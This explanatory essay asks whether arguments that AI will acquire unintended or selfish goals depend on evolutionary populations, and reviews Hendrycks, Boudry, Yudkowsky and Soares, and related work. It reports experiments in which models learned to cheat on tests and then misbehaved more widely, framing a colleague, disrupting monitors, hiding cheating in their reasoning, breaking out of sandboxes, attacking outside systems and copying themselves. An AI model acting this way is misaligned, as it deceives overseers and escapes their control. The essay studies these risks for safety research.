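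Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that AI systems are acquiring drives of this kind. Training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and the models seem to have developed an impulse to flatter that persists even when a user is losing touch with reality. To explain why a small mismatch might matter so much, Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the gap between what people enjoyed and what was good for them stayed small until new technology gave them fast food.

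### Different motives with the same score

The third step doesn't obviously require a population. Suppose a model could acquire either of two motives, helping users or pleasing them. For 98 of every 100 training questions, the most helpful answer is also the most pleasing, but for the other two, human raters prefer a flattering answer to a helpful one.

| Training questions | Score if the model aims to help | Score if it aims to please |
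|---|---|---|
| The 98 where the motives agree | 98 | 98 |
| All 100, with raters who fall for flattery | 98 | 100 |
| All 100, with raters who see through it | 100 | 98 |

In the first row, the reward doesn't favour either motive, so the outcome depends on which is easier for the model to learn. In the second row, training favours the wrong motive. If the two motives later lead to different answers in 20 of every 100 real conversations, a model that learned to please will give the worse answer in all 20.

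These scores would be the same if the model were one of a thousand competitors, or if the two motives belonged to two types of organism and the score were their number of offspring. The ambiguity comes from judging a mind by its results in a limited range of situations. A developer can reduce it with better raters or more varied questions, neither of which involves a population.

Beavers show the same ambiguity in nature. They respond to the sound of running water by plugging holes, which usually keeps a dam intact. In studies that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, beavers ignored visible leaks that people had made silent. Through most of the species' history, an urge to stop the sound and a desire for an intact dam would have led to nearly the same behaviour, and competition between beavers contributed little to this overlap.

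Natural selection requires a population, so in one sense every evolved motive depends on one. But the beaver's mismatch doesn't come from frequency-dependent selection, competition between lineages or lasting diversity. Speciation is even less relevant, since a squirrel would understand its urge to hide nuts no better if its species had never split from another.

### When success depends on others

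Another explanation of the human mismatch gives the population a larger role. The traits that lead to reproductive success can change, whereas a maths checker keeps accepting the same answers. When factory soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths were better hidden from birds than light ones and became more common. The light moths returned after the air improved. Rivals can also change which traits succeed. Some bacteria produce a toxin and an antidote to it, which helps them while they are rare because the toxin kills their competitors. Once all the surviving bacteria have the antidote, a strain that stops making the toxin grows faster because it saves resources. When the toxin has disappeared, strains that stop making the antidote grow faster for the same reason. Once the antidote has gone too, bacteria that make both have the advantage again.

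If human evolution was like this, it never had a single goal for people to miss. Our ancestors faced a long series of different demands, many of them set by other people, and most of us still want what those demands favoured: food, sex, allies and children. A developer who keeps the reward fixed might then match motives to training much more closely than evolution did.

One weakness of this account is that how stable the target looks depends on how one describes it. Selection favoured dark wings in some decades and light wings in others, but it always favoured wings that hid the moth. The same is true of training against opponents. A Go program may win many games with a crude trick until its opponents learn to defend against it, but the reward for winning never changes.

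Self-play can therefore reproduce the shifting demands with a single set of weights, as it does in the hawk-dove game, where fighting stops being the better strategy once the opponent fights too often. If shifting demands caused the human mismatch, models trained by self-play would be at risk of it, unlike models trained against a fixed checker.

But the mismatch can arise even with a fixed checker. The raters who fall for flattery apply the same standard throughout training, and the model still learns to please them. Changing demands can worsen the mismatch by leaving behind motives that are no longer useful. They can also help, because a motive that works against only one kind of opponent will fail against others, and training can then correct it.

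### Where friendship came from

Populations probably had a much greater influence on *which* unintended motives humans acquired, because friendship, romantic love and empathy could not have arisen in an animal that lived alone. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another chapter of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares trace friendship to the need for allies within a tribe and romantic love to human mating patterns. They guess that empathy arose because early humans had to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as a model of other people's, so imagining someone else's injury made them feel a trace of the pain.

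| Motive | Suggested origin | Did others of its kind help create it? |
|---|---|---|
| A squirrel's urge to hide nuts | Surviving the winter | Very little |
| Liking sugar | Getting enough calories | Very little |
| Friendship | Finding allies | Yes |
| Romantic love | Mating | Yes |
| A chatbot's flattery | Raters' approval | No |

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they doubt that developers could give AI systems friendlier motives by training them in simulated tribes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive. Selection had to build a whole brain from that, so it strongly favoured simple solutions. Genes that make an animal a real friend may be simpler than genes that encode a complete guide to seeming like one. A large neural network has room for such a guide.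 A model with 7 billion weights, stored at the usual two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, almost 19 times as much as the genome.

On this account, a population affects which unintended goals a mind has more than whether it has any. Training without a population would therefore be no safer, because it leaves out the conditions that made humans kind as well as those that made them competitive. This part of the argument is speculative. Yudkowsky and Soares call their story about empathy oversimplified and think biologists are probably still missing at least one vital cause.

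Language models also learn a great deal from human populations indirectly, through their training text. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model can predict what a friend would say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. Their reply shows that prediction alone doesn't guarantee the motive, but fine-tuning may still be able to build on what the model has learned about friendship. Natural selection had no such knowledge to build on in squirrels.

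### A genome is not a set of weights

One objection to the third step is that evolution and fine-tuning change different things. In a discussion of CuriousApe11's *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, one participant compares evolution to adjusting a model's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and an animal's lifetime learning to training the model.

Brains update far more often than genomes do. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.26 billion updates in 20 years. By the time the animal dies, its species' genome has changed slightly, once, and most of what the animal learned is lost. A person who grows up in a modern city therefore learns what to want in that city, not on the savannah, with a reward system that genes have shaped. Ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs of the same design on different data than like one trained model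 moved to a new setting. If so, the use of contraception is weak evidence about how a trained model will behave when its circumstances change.

Fine-tuning is also much more direct than selection, because it adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour, whereas selection could only influence behaviour by changing how brains develop. The mathematical match between selection and gradient descent doesn't remove this difference, since mathematically similar processes can change very different things.

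This objection rules out using the size of the human mismatch as a forecast for AI, but it doesn't make the outcome of training predictable. If the same design can acquire different goals from different data, a model's goals will depend on details of its training that developers change with every new model and may not understand.

A few population methods have evolution's two levels. In the Capture the Flag experiment, selection shaped the agents' internal rewards, and each agent learned from its own. An agent could therefore value flags much as people value sugar. If the rules had changed so that picking up flags was useless, the agents would probably have kept doing it until further selection or training altered their rewards. A designer could get the same two levels without a population by adjusting one agent's internal rewards and keeping the changes that helped. Ordinary fine-tuning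 has only one level, because the score changes the weights directly.

### What culture changed

The objection about two levels comes from a dispute over a different prediction, the sharp left turn, which holds that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of safety training, as human abilities leapt ahead of genetic evolution. Sceptics reply that the human leap had a special cause, which was that culture let people pass on what they had learned instead of losing it at death. They argue that AI developers have no comparably large waste to eliminate, so evolution gives no reason to expect a leap in AI abilities.

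Jan Kulveit disputes that history in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. Many animals already passed information to their young by other means, including imitation, chemical signals and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. About 10% of the neurons in two areas of the monkey brain are active both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it, which looks like a lot of neurons to devote to learning by imitation. Kulveit finds it suspicious that animals so well equipped to learn from each other would have missed a huge benefit from doing so. Culture may instead have started a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and compete. Since nobody knows which account is right, Kulveit concludes only that nobody can rule out the comparison with AI.

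Kulveit also remarks that evolution kept the brains of every species except humans "mostly aligned". If culture explains the exception, then a population mattered after all, because culture requires many minds that copy one another. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of how an idea can spread and influence behavior. Christians who believed that God had made all people felt obliged to send out missionaries, which spread the belief. The belief later contributed to the campaign against slavery, though genes for helping strangers on other continents played no part.

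The beaver example suggests a different reading of the exception. Other animals' motives also match reproduction only roughly, but these animals mostly live in the conditions where those motives evolved, so the mismatch rarely shows. On this reading, culture matters because it changed human surroundings so quickly. New surroundings can expose a mismatch in a single model as easily as in a population, and a model is in new surroundings whenever its users ask for something its training didn't cover.

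It is also unclear how far humans have diverged from what selection favoured. One commenter on Kulveit's essay compares about 8 billion humans with 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees and concludes that there is no mismatch to explain. Others point out that birth rates in industrial countries have fallen below replacement. Even so, contraception is only a partial break with the past, since foragers also limited their families, sometimes by infanticide, and most people today still want children.

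The argument has a weak version and a strong version. The weak version is that a motive can persist after it stops producing the result that selection or training rewarded. Humans clearly show this, and so do beavers. The strong version is that the resulting behaviour will come to bear almost no resemblance to the original aim. Human history so far supports this much less, but Yudkowsky and Soares need something close to it to conclude that a very capable AI would probably cause human extinction.

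### Dogs and hens

Animal breeding is in some ways a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders choose the selection criterion and control the environment, as developers do. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist draws this comparison and argues that breeding "basically works", since it has produced loyal dogs and meaty livestock. The optimist expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and friendliness would still be approximately friendly as they surpassed human intelligence.

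The pessimist answers with two cases in which selection produced unintended behaviour. In one, experimenters selected insects for small group size, hoping they would restrain their breeding, and got insects that ate larvae. In the other, breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop and got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive.

The hens' failure depends on having rivals. Suppose that each of four hens in a coop lays 5 eggs a week, and that a bully lays one extra egg but costs every other hen one:

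| Bullies in the coop | A bully lays | A calm hen lays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | – | 12 |

A breeder who keeps the best layer from the mixed coop will pick the bully, and after a few generations the coop will produce 12 eggs instead of 20. Choosing between whole coops by their total egg production would favour the calm hens.

Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning can't fail in quite this way, because one sampled answer can't make another wrong. The hens' problem returns only if developers make the rewards depend on one another, for example by scoring models on their wins against each other.

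The insect example is a better warning for a single lineage. Eating larvae keeps a group small, so the insects met the criterion in a way the experimenters had overlooked. A single model can do the same whenever the intended way to score well isn't the easiest.

Breeders also have much less control than developers, because they can work only with existing variation and they judge whole animals. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* points out that developers can supply as much detailed guidance as they like, which leaves less room for surprising solutions. That is true of training on examples, where every word of a 1,000-word answer is a target for the model. Reinforcement learning is more like breeding. A checker that marks the same answer right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, and doesn't show how the model should have reached the answer. The pessimist makes this point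 in the dialogue, and the optimist replies that reinforcement learning only steers a model that has already learned most of its abilities from human text. That reply becomes weaker as developers use more reinforcement learning.

### Cheating without a breeding population

Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence than squirrels or hens do. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, such as fooling the tests instead of solving the programming problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small grid worlds that earlier researchers designed to study safety. Reinforcement learning did not correct the failures, and the paper concludes that they are a structural consequence of having capable models optimize imperfect stand-ins for what people want.

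Cheating on tests is a fairly narrow fault. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that it can spread. Models that learned to cheat in the company's own training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this result with open models. As Golechha, Black and Bloom report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they used two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's open models, ranging from 7 billion to 120 billion weights. The experiment went as follows:

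1. They set hard programming problems in an environment with three known loopholes. One let a program quit with a signal of success before the tests ran.
2. They told the models about the loopholes in one of two ways. Some models got a description in their instructions, along with a request not to use it. Others first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and papers that discussed the loopholes.
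3. They trained each model with a variant of GRPO that rewarded it mainly for passing the tests, by whatever means.
4. They gave the trained models six tests of misbehaviour. For comparison, they also trained models in the same way with the loopholes closed.

All four models learned to cheat under most settings when their instructions described the loopholes. After training on the articles, only the Olmo models did. The table lists some of the worst results, as percentages of misaligned responses. Each of the two separate tests is named after the misconduct it measures.

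| Model | Source of the loopholes | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Articles | 65 | 4 | 12.8 |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Articles | 39 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Articles | 25 | 9 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Articles | 15 | 15 | 5.7 |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 27 | 7 | 6.4 |
| OpenAI 20B | Instructions | 4 | 18 | 4.1 |

The worst score, from the first run of the 7-billion-weight model, comes mostly from one test, Frame Colleague. The run averages about 2% across the other five tests. That model's comparison version also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour with the loopholes closed, so Golechha and colleagues are less sure that cheating caused the rise. The evidence is clearer for the larger Olmo model, although the invented articles had made it misbehave somewhat more before any reinforcement learning. In an experiment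 that combined the articles with the instructions, the largest OpenAI model learned to cheat, but its misbehaviour score fell.

Anthropic researchers have since produced a much more striking case on purpose. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained one large model in 80 of the company's own environments that they knew were open to cheating. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a normal training run in which the company had made little effort to prevent cheating. In simulated computer-security tasks, the resulting model broke out of its permitted area and attacked outside systems to get the answers. The model they started from never made unauthorized attacks.

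A comparison with the starting version can't by itself separate the effect of cheating from that of so much extra reinforcement learning. The closed loopholes in the UK experiment are a better control, but those results were weaker. Together, the two experiments make it likely that rewarding one kind of misconduct can encourage others. Both used single-lineage training, so training can produce serious unintended behaviour without a breeding population.

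The experiments fit Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in that the developers didn't get the motive they wanted, but fit it less well in that the motive they got was close to the reward itself. The large model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy whatever was grading it. In tests with no obvious grader and no way to earn a reward through misconduct, it appeared well behaved, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the task at hand. Hardly any humans care directly about genetic fitness, so the model is more like a person obsessed with having as many descendants as possible than a person with a weakness for sugar.

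### When no rival can replace a flawed model

A population might still help remove unintended goals after they appear. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many successful systems as having two levels. A fast process learns from a signal that may be misleading, while a slow and wasteful process, such as death or bankruptcy, removes whatever fails in reality. A company's managers can pursue the wrong target for years, but eventually the company runs out of money and a competitor takes its customers. A single lineage has no equivalent of this slower process.

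Population-based training could supply the slower process only if it chose between models by a more accurate measure than the reward. Suppose an honest learner passes 80% of its tests, while a cheating one passes 95% but solves only 60% of the problems. A program that copies the learner with the most passes will spread the cheat. To remove it, the program could copy the learner with the most real solutions, but somebody has to be able to construct a measure that counts them.

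A population is more dangerous than a single model when the measure is flawed. If one learner has a 10% chance of finding a loophole during training, the chance that at least one of eight finds it is about 57%, and copying then spreads it to the rest.

The faults that matter most are hard to measure accurately. Qi and colleagues report that it is very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that their cheating model is misaligned. In a 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found. The company has added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, but says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

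A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal cheating either. When Golechha and colleagues penalized models for drifting from their original behaviour, the models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A program that selected models by reading their reasoning would have favoured these over ones that cheated openly.

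## Does the argument from selfish traits depend on populations?

The argument that AI systems will evolve selfish traits depends on a population, because a selfish organism, in the evolutionary sense, spreads its own genes at the expense of others. The argument from unintended goals does not require a population, just as a squirrel's urge to hide nuts can be understood without reference to other squirrels. The strength of the argument from selfish traits depends on where a population of AI systems exists and which of its members people or programs copy.

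### Hendrycks's premises

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the fullest version of the argument. It has six steps:

1. Many AI systems will exist at once, and they will differ, because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones. Developers needn't copy weights for this, since reusing a design, a dataset or a training environment also passes on traits.
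3. Developers and users will copy or imitate some systems more than others.
4. These are Lewontin's three conditions, so natural selection will act on AI systems.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, and Hendrycks argues that AI development isn't one of them.
6. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour, whatever the motive. A male lion that kills another male's cubs spreads its own genes, because the mother will mate again sooner, but it doesn't intend to spread them. An AI agent counts as selfish if it spreads its own information in ways that harm people.

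Hendrycks's main illustration compares a business agent with the rule "never break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and sometimes something more profitable, so its owner prospers and competitors adopt similar agents. In the same way, a system that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off.

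Even a perfect method for training a safe model wouldn't answer this argument. Hendrycks expects that if some developers built altruistic systems, others would build less altruistic ones that would outcompete them.

### What Lewontin's conditions leave open

To show that evolution doesn't depend on biology, Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let w be the number of copies that an agent leaves and w̄ the average of w. Let z be the trait, here 1 if the agent breaks rules when it can avoid detection and 0 if it never does. Then

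change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄.

Cov(w, z) is the covariance between copying and the trait, which is positive if rule-breakers leave more copies. Dividing it by w̄ gives the effect of selection. Δz is the average difference between an agent and its copies, and E is the average over all parents. The E term gives the effect of transmission, which is the change that occurs as a trait passes from parent to copy.

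Suppose that there are four agents, two of which break rules:

| What happens | Effect of selection | Effect of transmission | Rule-breakers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rule-breaker leaves 3 copies, each honest agent 1 | +0.25 | 0 | 75% |
| Customers find out, so each rule-breaker leaves 1 copy, each honest agent 3 | −0.25 | 0 | 25% |
| Each rule-breaker leaves 3 copies, but developers retrain half of those to be honest | +0.25 | −0.375 | 37.5% |

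Lewontin's conditions can hold in all three rows, so step 5 of the argument doesn't follow from step 4 alone. Hendrycks also has to show that selfish systems will leave more copies and that developers won't correct the copies fast enough.

Part of the evidence is historical. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to neural networks because these worked better, although they are much harder to understand. This shows that competition can override one safety property, being easy to understand. But being hard to understand counts as selfish only under a very broad definition. Hendrycks does use a broad definition, under which an AI that automates somebody's job counts as selfish even if it doesn't know what a human is. Broadening the definition makes step 5 easier to accept but step 6 less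 alarming.

### Where a population exists

Some groups of AI systems that look like populations don't meet the conditions, as the comparison between training and evolution showed. Others meet them but differ in who controls the copying.

| Level | Do some variants leave more copies? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in one GRPO batch | No, answers have no offspring | – |
| Running copies of one chatbot | No, they all have the same weights | – |
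| One developer's checkpoints | Yes, for a generation or two | The developer's tests |
| Learners in population-based training | Yes, repeatedly | A validation score |
| Products on the market | Yes, but they also borrow from one another | Customers, developers and regulators |
| Open-weight models and their derivatives | Yes | Anybody who downloads and modifies a model |

Hendrycks is mostly concerned with the market. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that products on the market meet Lewontin's conditions but consider them a marginal case. They use Godfrey-Smith's later idea that processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In typical biological evolution, offspring inherit from one or two parents and differ from them slightly. AI companies take ideas from many competitors at once and sometimes redesign a system from scratch.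 Above all, people with some understanding of the technology choose what to build next. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly altered copies of itself.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, look more like a breeding population. Outsiders fine-tune them, publish the results, and then fine-tune those, without needing the original developer's approval.

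### Family trees on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reconstructed the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing AI models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct offspring, five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own. Reproduction is therefore very unequal, as Hendrycks's third step requires.

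Most lineages are short, however. The records contain 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. The parent was also a fine-tuned model in 40,922 of these, or about 21%, so roughly four out of five fine-tuned models are one step from their base. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models account for 21% of Hugging Face downloads, and models with at least two rounds of modification account for 7%. Lenski's bacteria, by contrast, have had tens of thousands of generations to adapt. A few generations can spread a trait that already exists, but they leave little time for a complex new one to build up through many small changes. The real lineages may be somewhat longer, because Laufer and colleagues could count only the relationships that developers had recorded.

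They also compared relatives, using each model's metadata, such as its licence, language and task, as a stand-in for DNA. With random mutation, a model should resemble its parent more than it resembles its siblings. Suppose a parent has 100 listed traits and each of two offspring changes ten at random. Each offspring then differs from the parent in ten traits, but the two differ from each other in nearly twenty. If eight of the ten changes were the same in both, the siblings would differ in only four. On Hugging Face, siblings did resemble each other more than they resembled their parent, so fine-tuned models tend to change in the same directions.

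Licences changed in about 15% of the recorded cases, and 84% of these changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones. Documentation also shrank, averaging about half the length of the parent model's documentation. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressures from the market or developers' habits are shaping the models.

In the Price equation, these are transmission effects, because they compare parents with their offspring. A test for selection would check whether models with a given trait have more offspring than models without it. Software could also produce part of the pattern. About 30% of the derived models have documentation marked as automatically generated, and two people who use the same fine-tuning program may get the same labels without choosing them. The labels also don't record whether a model deceives people or resists being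 switched off.

The licences do provide evidence about control. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a modified version to pass on the same terms, but many people have dropped this requirement. When a Gemma descendant has a different licence, it is most often one of two permissive licences with no such requirement.

### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. Steps 1 to 4 use Lewontin's minimal definition, which also covers a farmer choosing which sheep to breed. Step 5 relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses. A breeder can make selfishness a disadvantage. For example, people have often killed dogs that attacked humans, or prevented them from breeding, and so produced animals that are mostly gentle and obedient.

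Biologists usually consider a species domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems qualify easily, because people decide which ones to develop, release and discontinue. They also point out that domesticated doesn't mean safe. Some breeders wanted aggressive dogs, and an army might want lethal AI, but the danger would then come from what the breeder wanted.

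Hendrycks anticipated part of this in an appendix, where he argues that the people who choose between AI systems aren't free to choose the safest, because a company that does so may lose to one that doesn't. On this view, selecting an AI to be more competitive is natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition didn't erode safety in aviation or nuclear power. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad records. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over several decades, under strict regulation.

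These cases resemble the table row where customers find out. An air crash is obvious, whereas Hendrycks's less scrupulous agent succeeds because nobody catches it. Boudry and Friederich accept that neural networks are opaque, but note that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. One of their own examples shows the limits of that comparison. New potato varieties were sometimes poisonous, and people could discover this by eating them, but a deceptive model may not produce any symptom that its developer can trace to the cause.

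A related worry is that a selfish AI that understands how humans choose between models could behave well until it has been chosen. Boudry and Friederich think this is close to circular, because it assumes the AI is already selfish. That is a fair reply to the claim that selection would create selfishness out of nothing, but selection never creates the variants it acts on. If training occasionally produced a selfish model by some other route, and tests couldn't distinguish it from an honest one, selection wouldn't remove it. Selection would favour the selfish model only if it also scored higher.

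### Breeders and ecosystems

Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, a paper in *PNAS*. According to the abstract on The Living Library, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. In ecosystem scenarios, they write, "selfish replication reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation".

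One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody gives the programs a goal, and over many generations some of them evolve into parasites. Tierra shows that software can evolve selfish behaviour without any intelligence, but its programs controlled their own copying, which current AI products mostly don't.

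Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also think that breeding is less safe for AI than for animals. Farmers select for traits such as milk yield, and a cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping. AI developers select for cognitive ability, so each generation could be harder to control than the last. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that selecting for this ability could make systems better at deceiving people and evading control.

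Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have bred chess programs for ability for decades, and the programs are no harder to control although they easily beat every human. Ability and the inclination to use it against people are separate traits. The example supports that distinction, but it is weak evidence about broader abilities, because a chess program can only choose chess moves. An agent that can write code and find security flaws has skills that would help it escape if it had a reason to. Breeding for cognitive ability could therefore make a rare failure more dangerous without making it more common.

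The two sides also disagree about whether selection by many independent breeders still counts as breeding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that open-weight models have so many independent selectors, including hobbyists, competitors and criminals, that the process is more like ecology than breeding. A company may select for obedience, but a platform that adapts the company's model may then select for holding users' attention or getting past filters. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan, and that breeders with different aims should produce different kinds of AI, just as they produced different kinds of dog.

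The Hugging Face data partly support both positions. People adapt models for many purposes, but the models' licences drifted in a consistent direction even though nobody coordinated the change. Many people working independently can therefore still push a trait the same way if they share an incentive or a habit. The data can't show whether they share one that favours deceptive or uncontrollable models.

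Darwin distinguished *methodical selection*, which is deliberate breeding towards a goal, from *unconscious selection*, in which people keep the animals or plants they like best and traits build up that nobody planned. A simple division into breeders and ecosystems can obscure this second, intermediate case. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"*, a study of Darwin's work, reports that Darwin thought unconscious selection had been fundamental in the history of domestication. A company that keeps whichever chatbot its users return to most might breed for flattery in this way, even though it fully controls which models it copies. Boudry would classify this as domestication and blame the pursuit of profit. He seems right about the cause, but the flattery would still be unintended.

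Research systems can also combine features of both scenarios. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, uses a language model to write a modified version, tests that version on programming problems, and adds it to the archive if it is good or interesting enough. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this system as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that humans still determine which agents have offspring, because they chose the programming problems.

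### Could AI go feral?

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without supervision and competed for resources would probably evolve to be selfish. They disagree with him about how close this scenario is.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that imperfect attempts to wipe out such systems would make matters worse, as antibiotics do when they leave resistant bacteria alive. Suppose 1% of 10,000 self-copying programs can hide from a scanner, and the scanner deletes 99% of the ordinary programs but only half of the hidden ones. That leaves 99 ordinary programs and 50 hidden ones, so the hidden programs' share of the population rises from 1% to 34%. If the survivors multiply to 10,000 again in the same proportions, a second scan raises that share to 96%. Boudry accepts the mechanism but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus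 software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and in which they exploited security flaws in other computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make an uncontrolled ecosystem possible.

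Copying alone isn't enough for evolution, because selection needs variation and digital copies are normally exact, as a chatbot's running copies are. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as marginal cases for this reason. An agent that also fine-tuned its copies, or rewrote the software around them, would introduce variation. If it chose the changes deliberately, it would be breeding its own descendants. This could be dangerous too, but the danger would depend more on the agent's existing goals than on selection.

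One reader of Boudry's later essay on the debate points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test scored them (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). The agents had escaped human control, at least briefly, but they had not evolved this behaviour by copying themselves over generations. The incident is stronger evidence that trained models can evade containment than that selection has made them selfish.

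If AI went feral, it would start from a domesticated design. Another reader notes that feral dogs keep many of the traits bred into their ancestors and remain friendlier than wolves. Still, *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have returned to the wild, stresses that domestication isn't always one-way. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable way to tell when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to require controls on its replication. Without one, the two sides can classify the same system differently.

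### When a program copies the best score

Population-based training is a clear breeder scenario, because the developer writes the test that decides which models the program copies. A drive to survive would not protect a model, because the program overwrites any model whose score falls too far behind. In the Price equation, the covariance between selfishness and copying is zero unless selfishness changes the score.

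In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry makes a similar point about deception. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds because its ancestors survived by doing so, but a chatbot has no comparable stake in misleading a user, since its propagation does not depend on being believed. Eric Drexler's *The Resource Frame* likewise argues that reproduction is essential for organisms but optional for AI, which people can build and copy.

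This is more convincing for a single conversation than for a whole training process. If misleading answers raise a model's score, and a program copies whichever model scores best, then whether the model gets copied does depend on those answers. Hendrycks describes the same mechanism on a larger scale, where people copy the systems that look most successful without noticing that some of them use harmful methods.

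Suppose two models each try 100 programming problems. The honest model solves 70. The other solves 65, but it has found a flaw in the grading program that lets it pass another 10.

| | Honest model | Exploiting model | Average before copying | Average after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 75 |
| Problems really solved | 70 | 65 | 67.5 | 65 |

Under the rule Xu and colleagues used, a low-ranked learner copies a better one if it trails by more than 5% of the best score, which is 3.75 points here. The honest model is 5 points behind, so it copies the exploiting model's weights. The average score rises by 2.5 points while the number of problems solved falls by the same amount. The exploit has spread to the whole population, although neither model had any tendency to preserve or copy itself.

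The same flaw can spread through a single lineage through the reward. Suppose that on one problem with the flaw, an honest attempt passes half the time and an exploit always passes. If two of eight answers use the exploit and three of the six honest ones pass, the average reward is 5/8, or 0.625. In the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, each answer that passes gets an advantage of +0.375 and each failure gets −0.625. The advantages sum to +0.75 for the two exploits and −0.75 for the six honest attempts, so the update makes exploiting more likely. In the Price equation, this change is entirely an effect of transmission, because the one model has exactly one successor.

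So this kind of failure doesn't require a population. In population-based training, each learner usually also trains on a reward, so copying adds a second route to the failure. If the exploit had raised the score only to 72, the 2-point gap would have been too small to trigger copying. Reward training has no such threshold, so even a slight advantage shifts the model's probabilities a little at every step.

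Copying a model also copies all its other traits, including those no test measured. If the exploiting model happened to flatter users more than the honest one, the flattery would spread too. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a neutral or mildly harmful gene spreads because it sits near a useful one. Updates to a single model can also have side effects, because its behaviours share weights, but they don't replace all of its behaviours at once with another model's.

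The difference matters most when the flaw is in the validation test and not in the reward. In single-lineage training, the developer might choose a bad checkpoint because of the flaw, but the updates don't push the model towards exploiting it, because the test provides no training signal. In population-based training, a learner that happens to exploit the flaw can take over the population, because the program may copy models by their validation scores dozens of times in one run. Developers can look for such exploits with further tests that affect neither the reward nor the copying, although an exploit will pass those too if they contain the same flaw.
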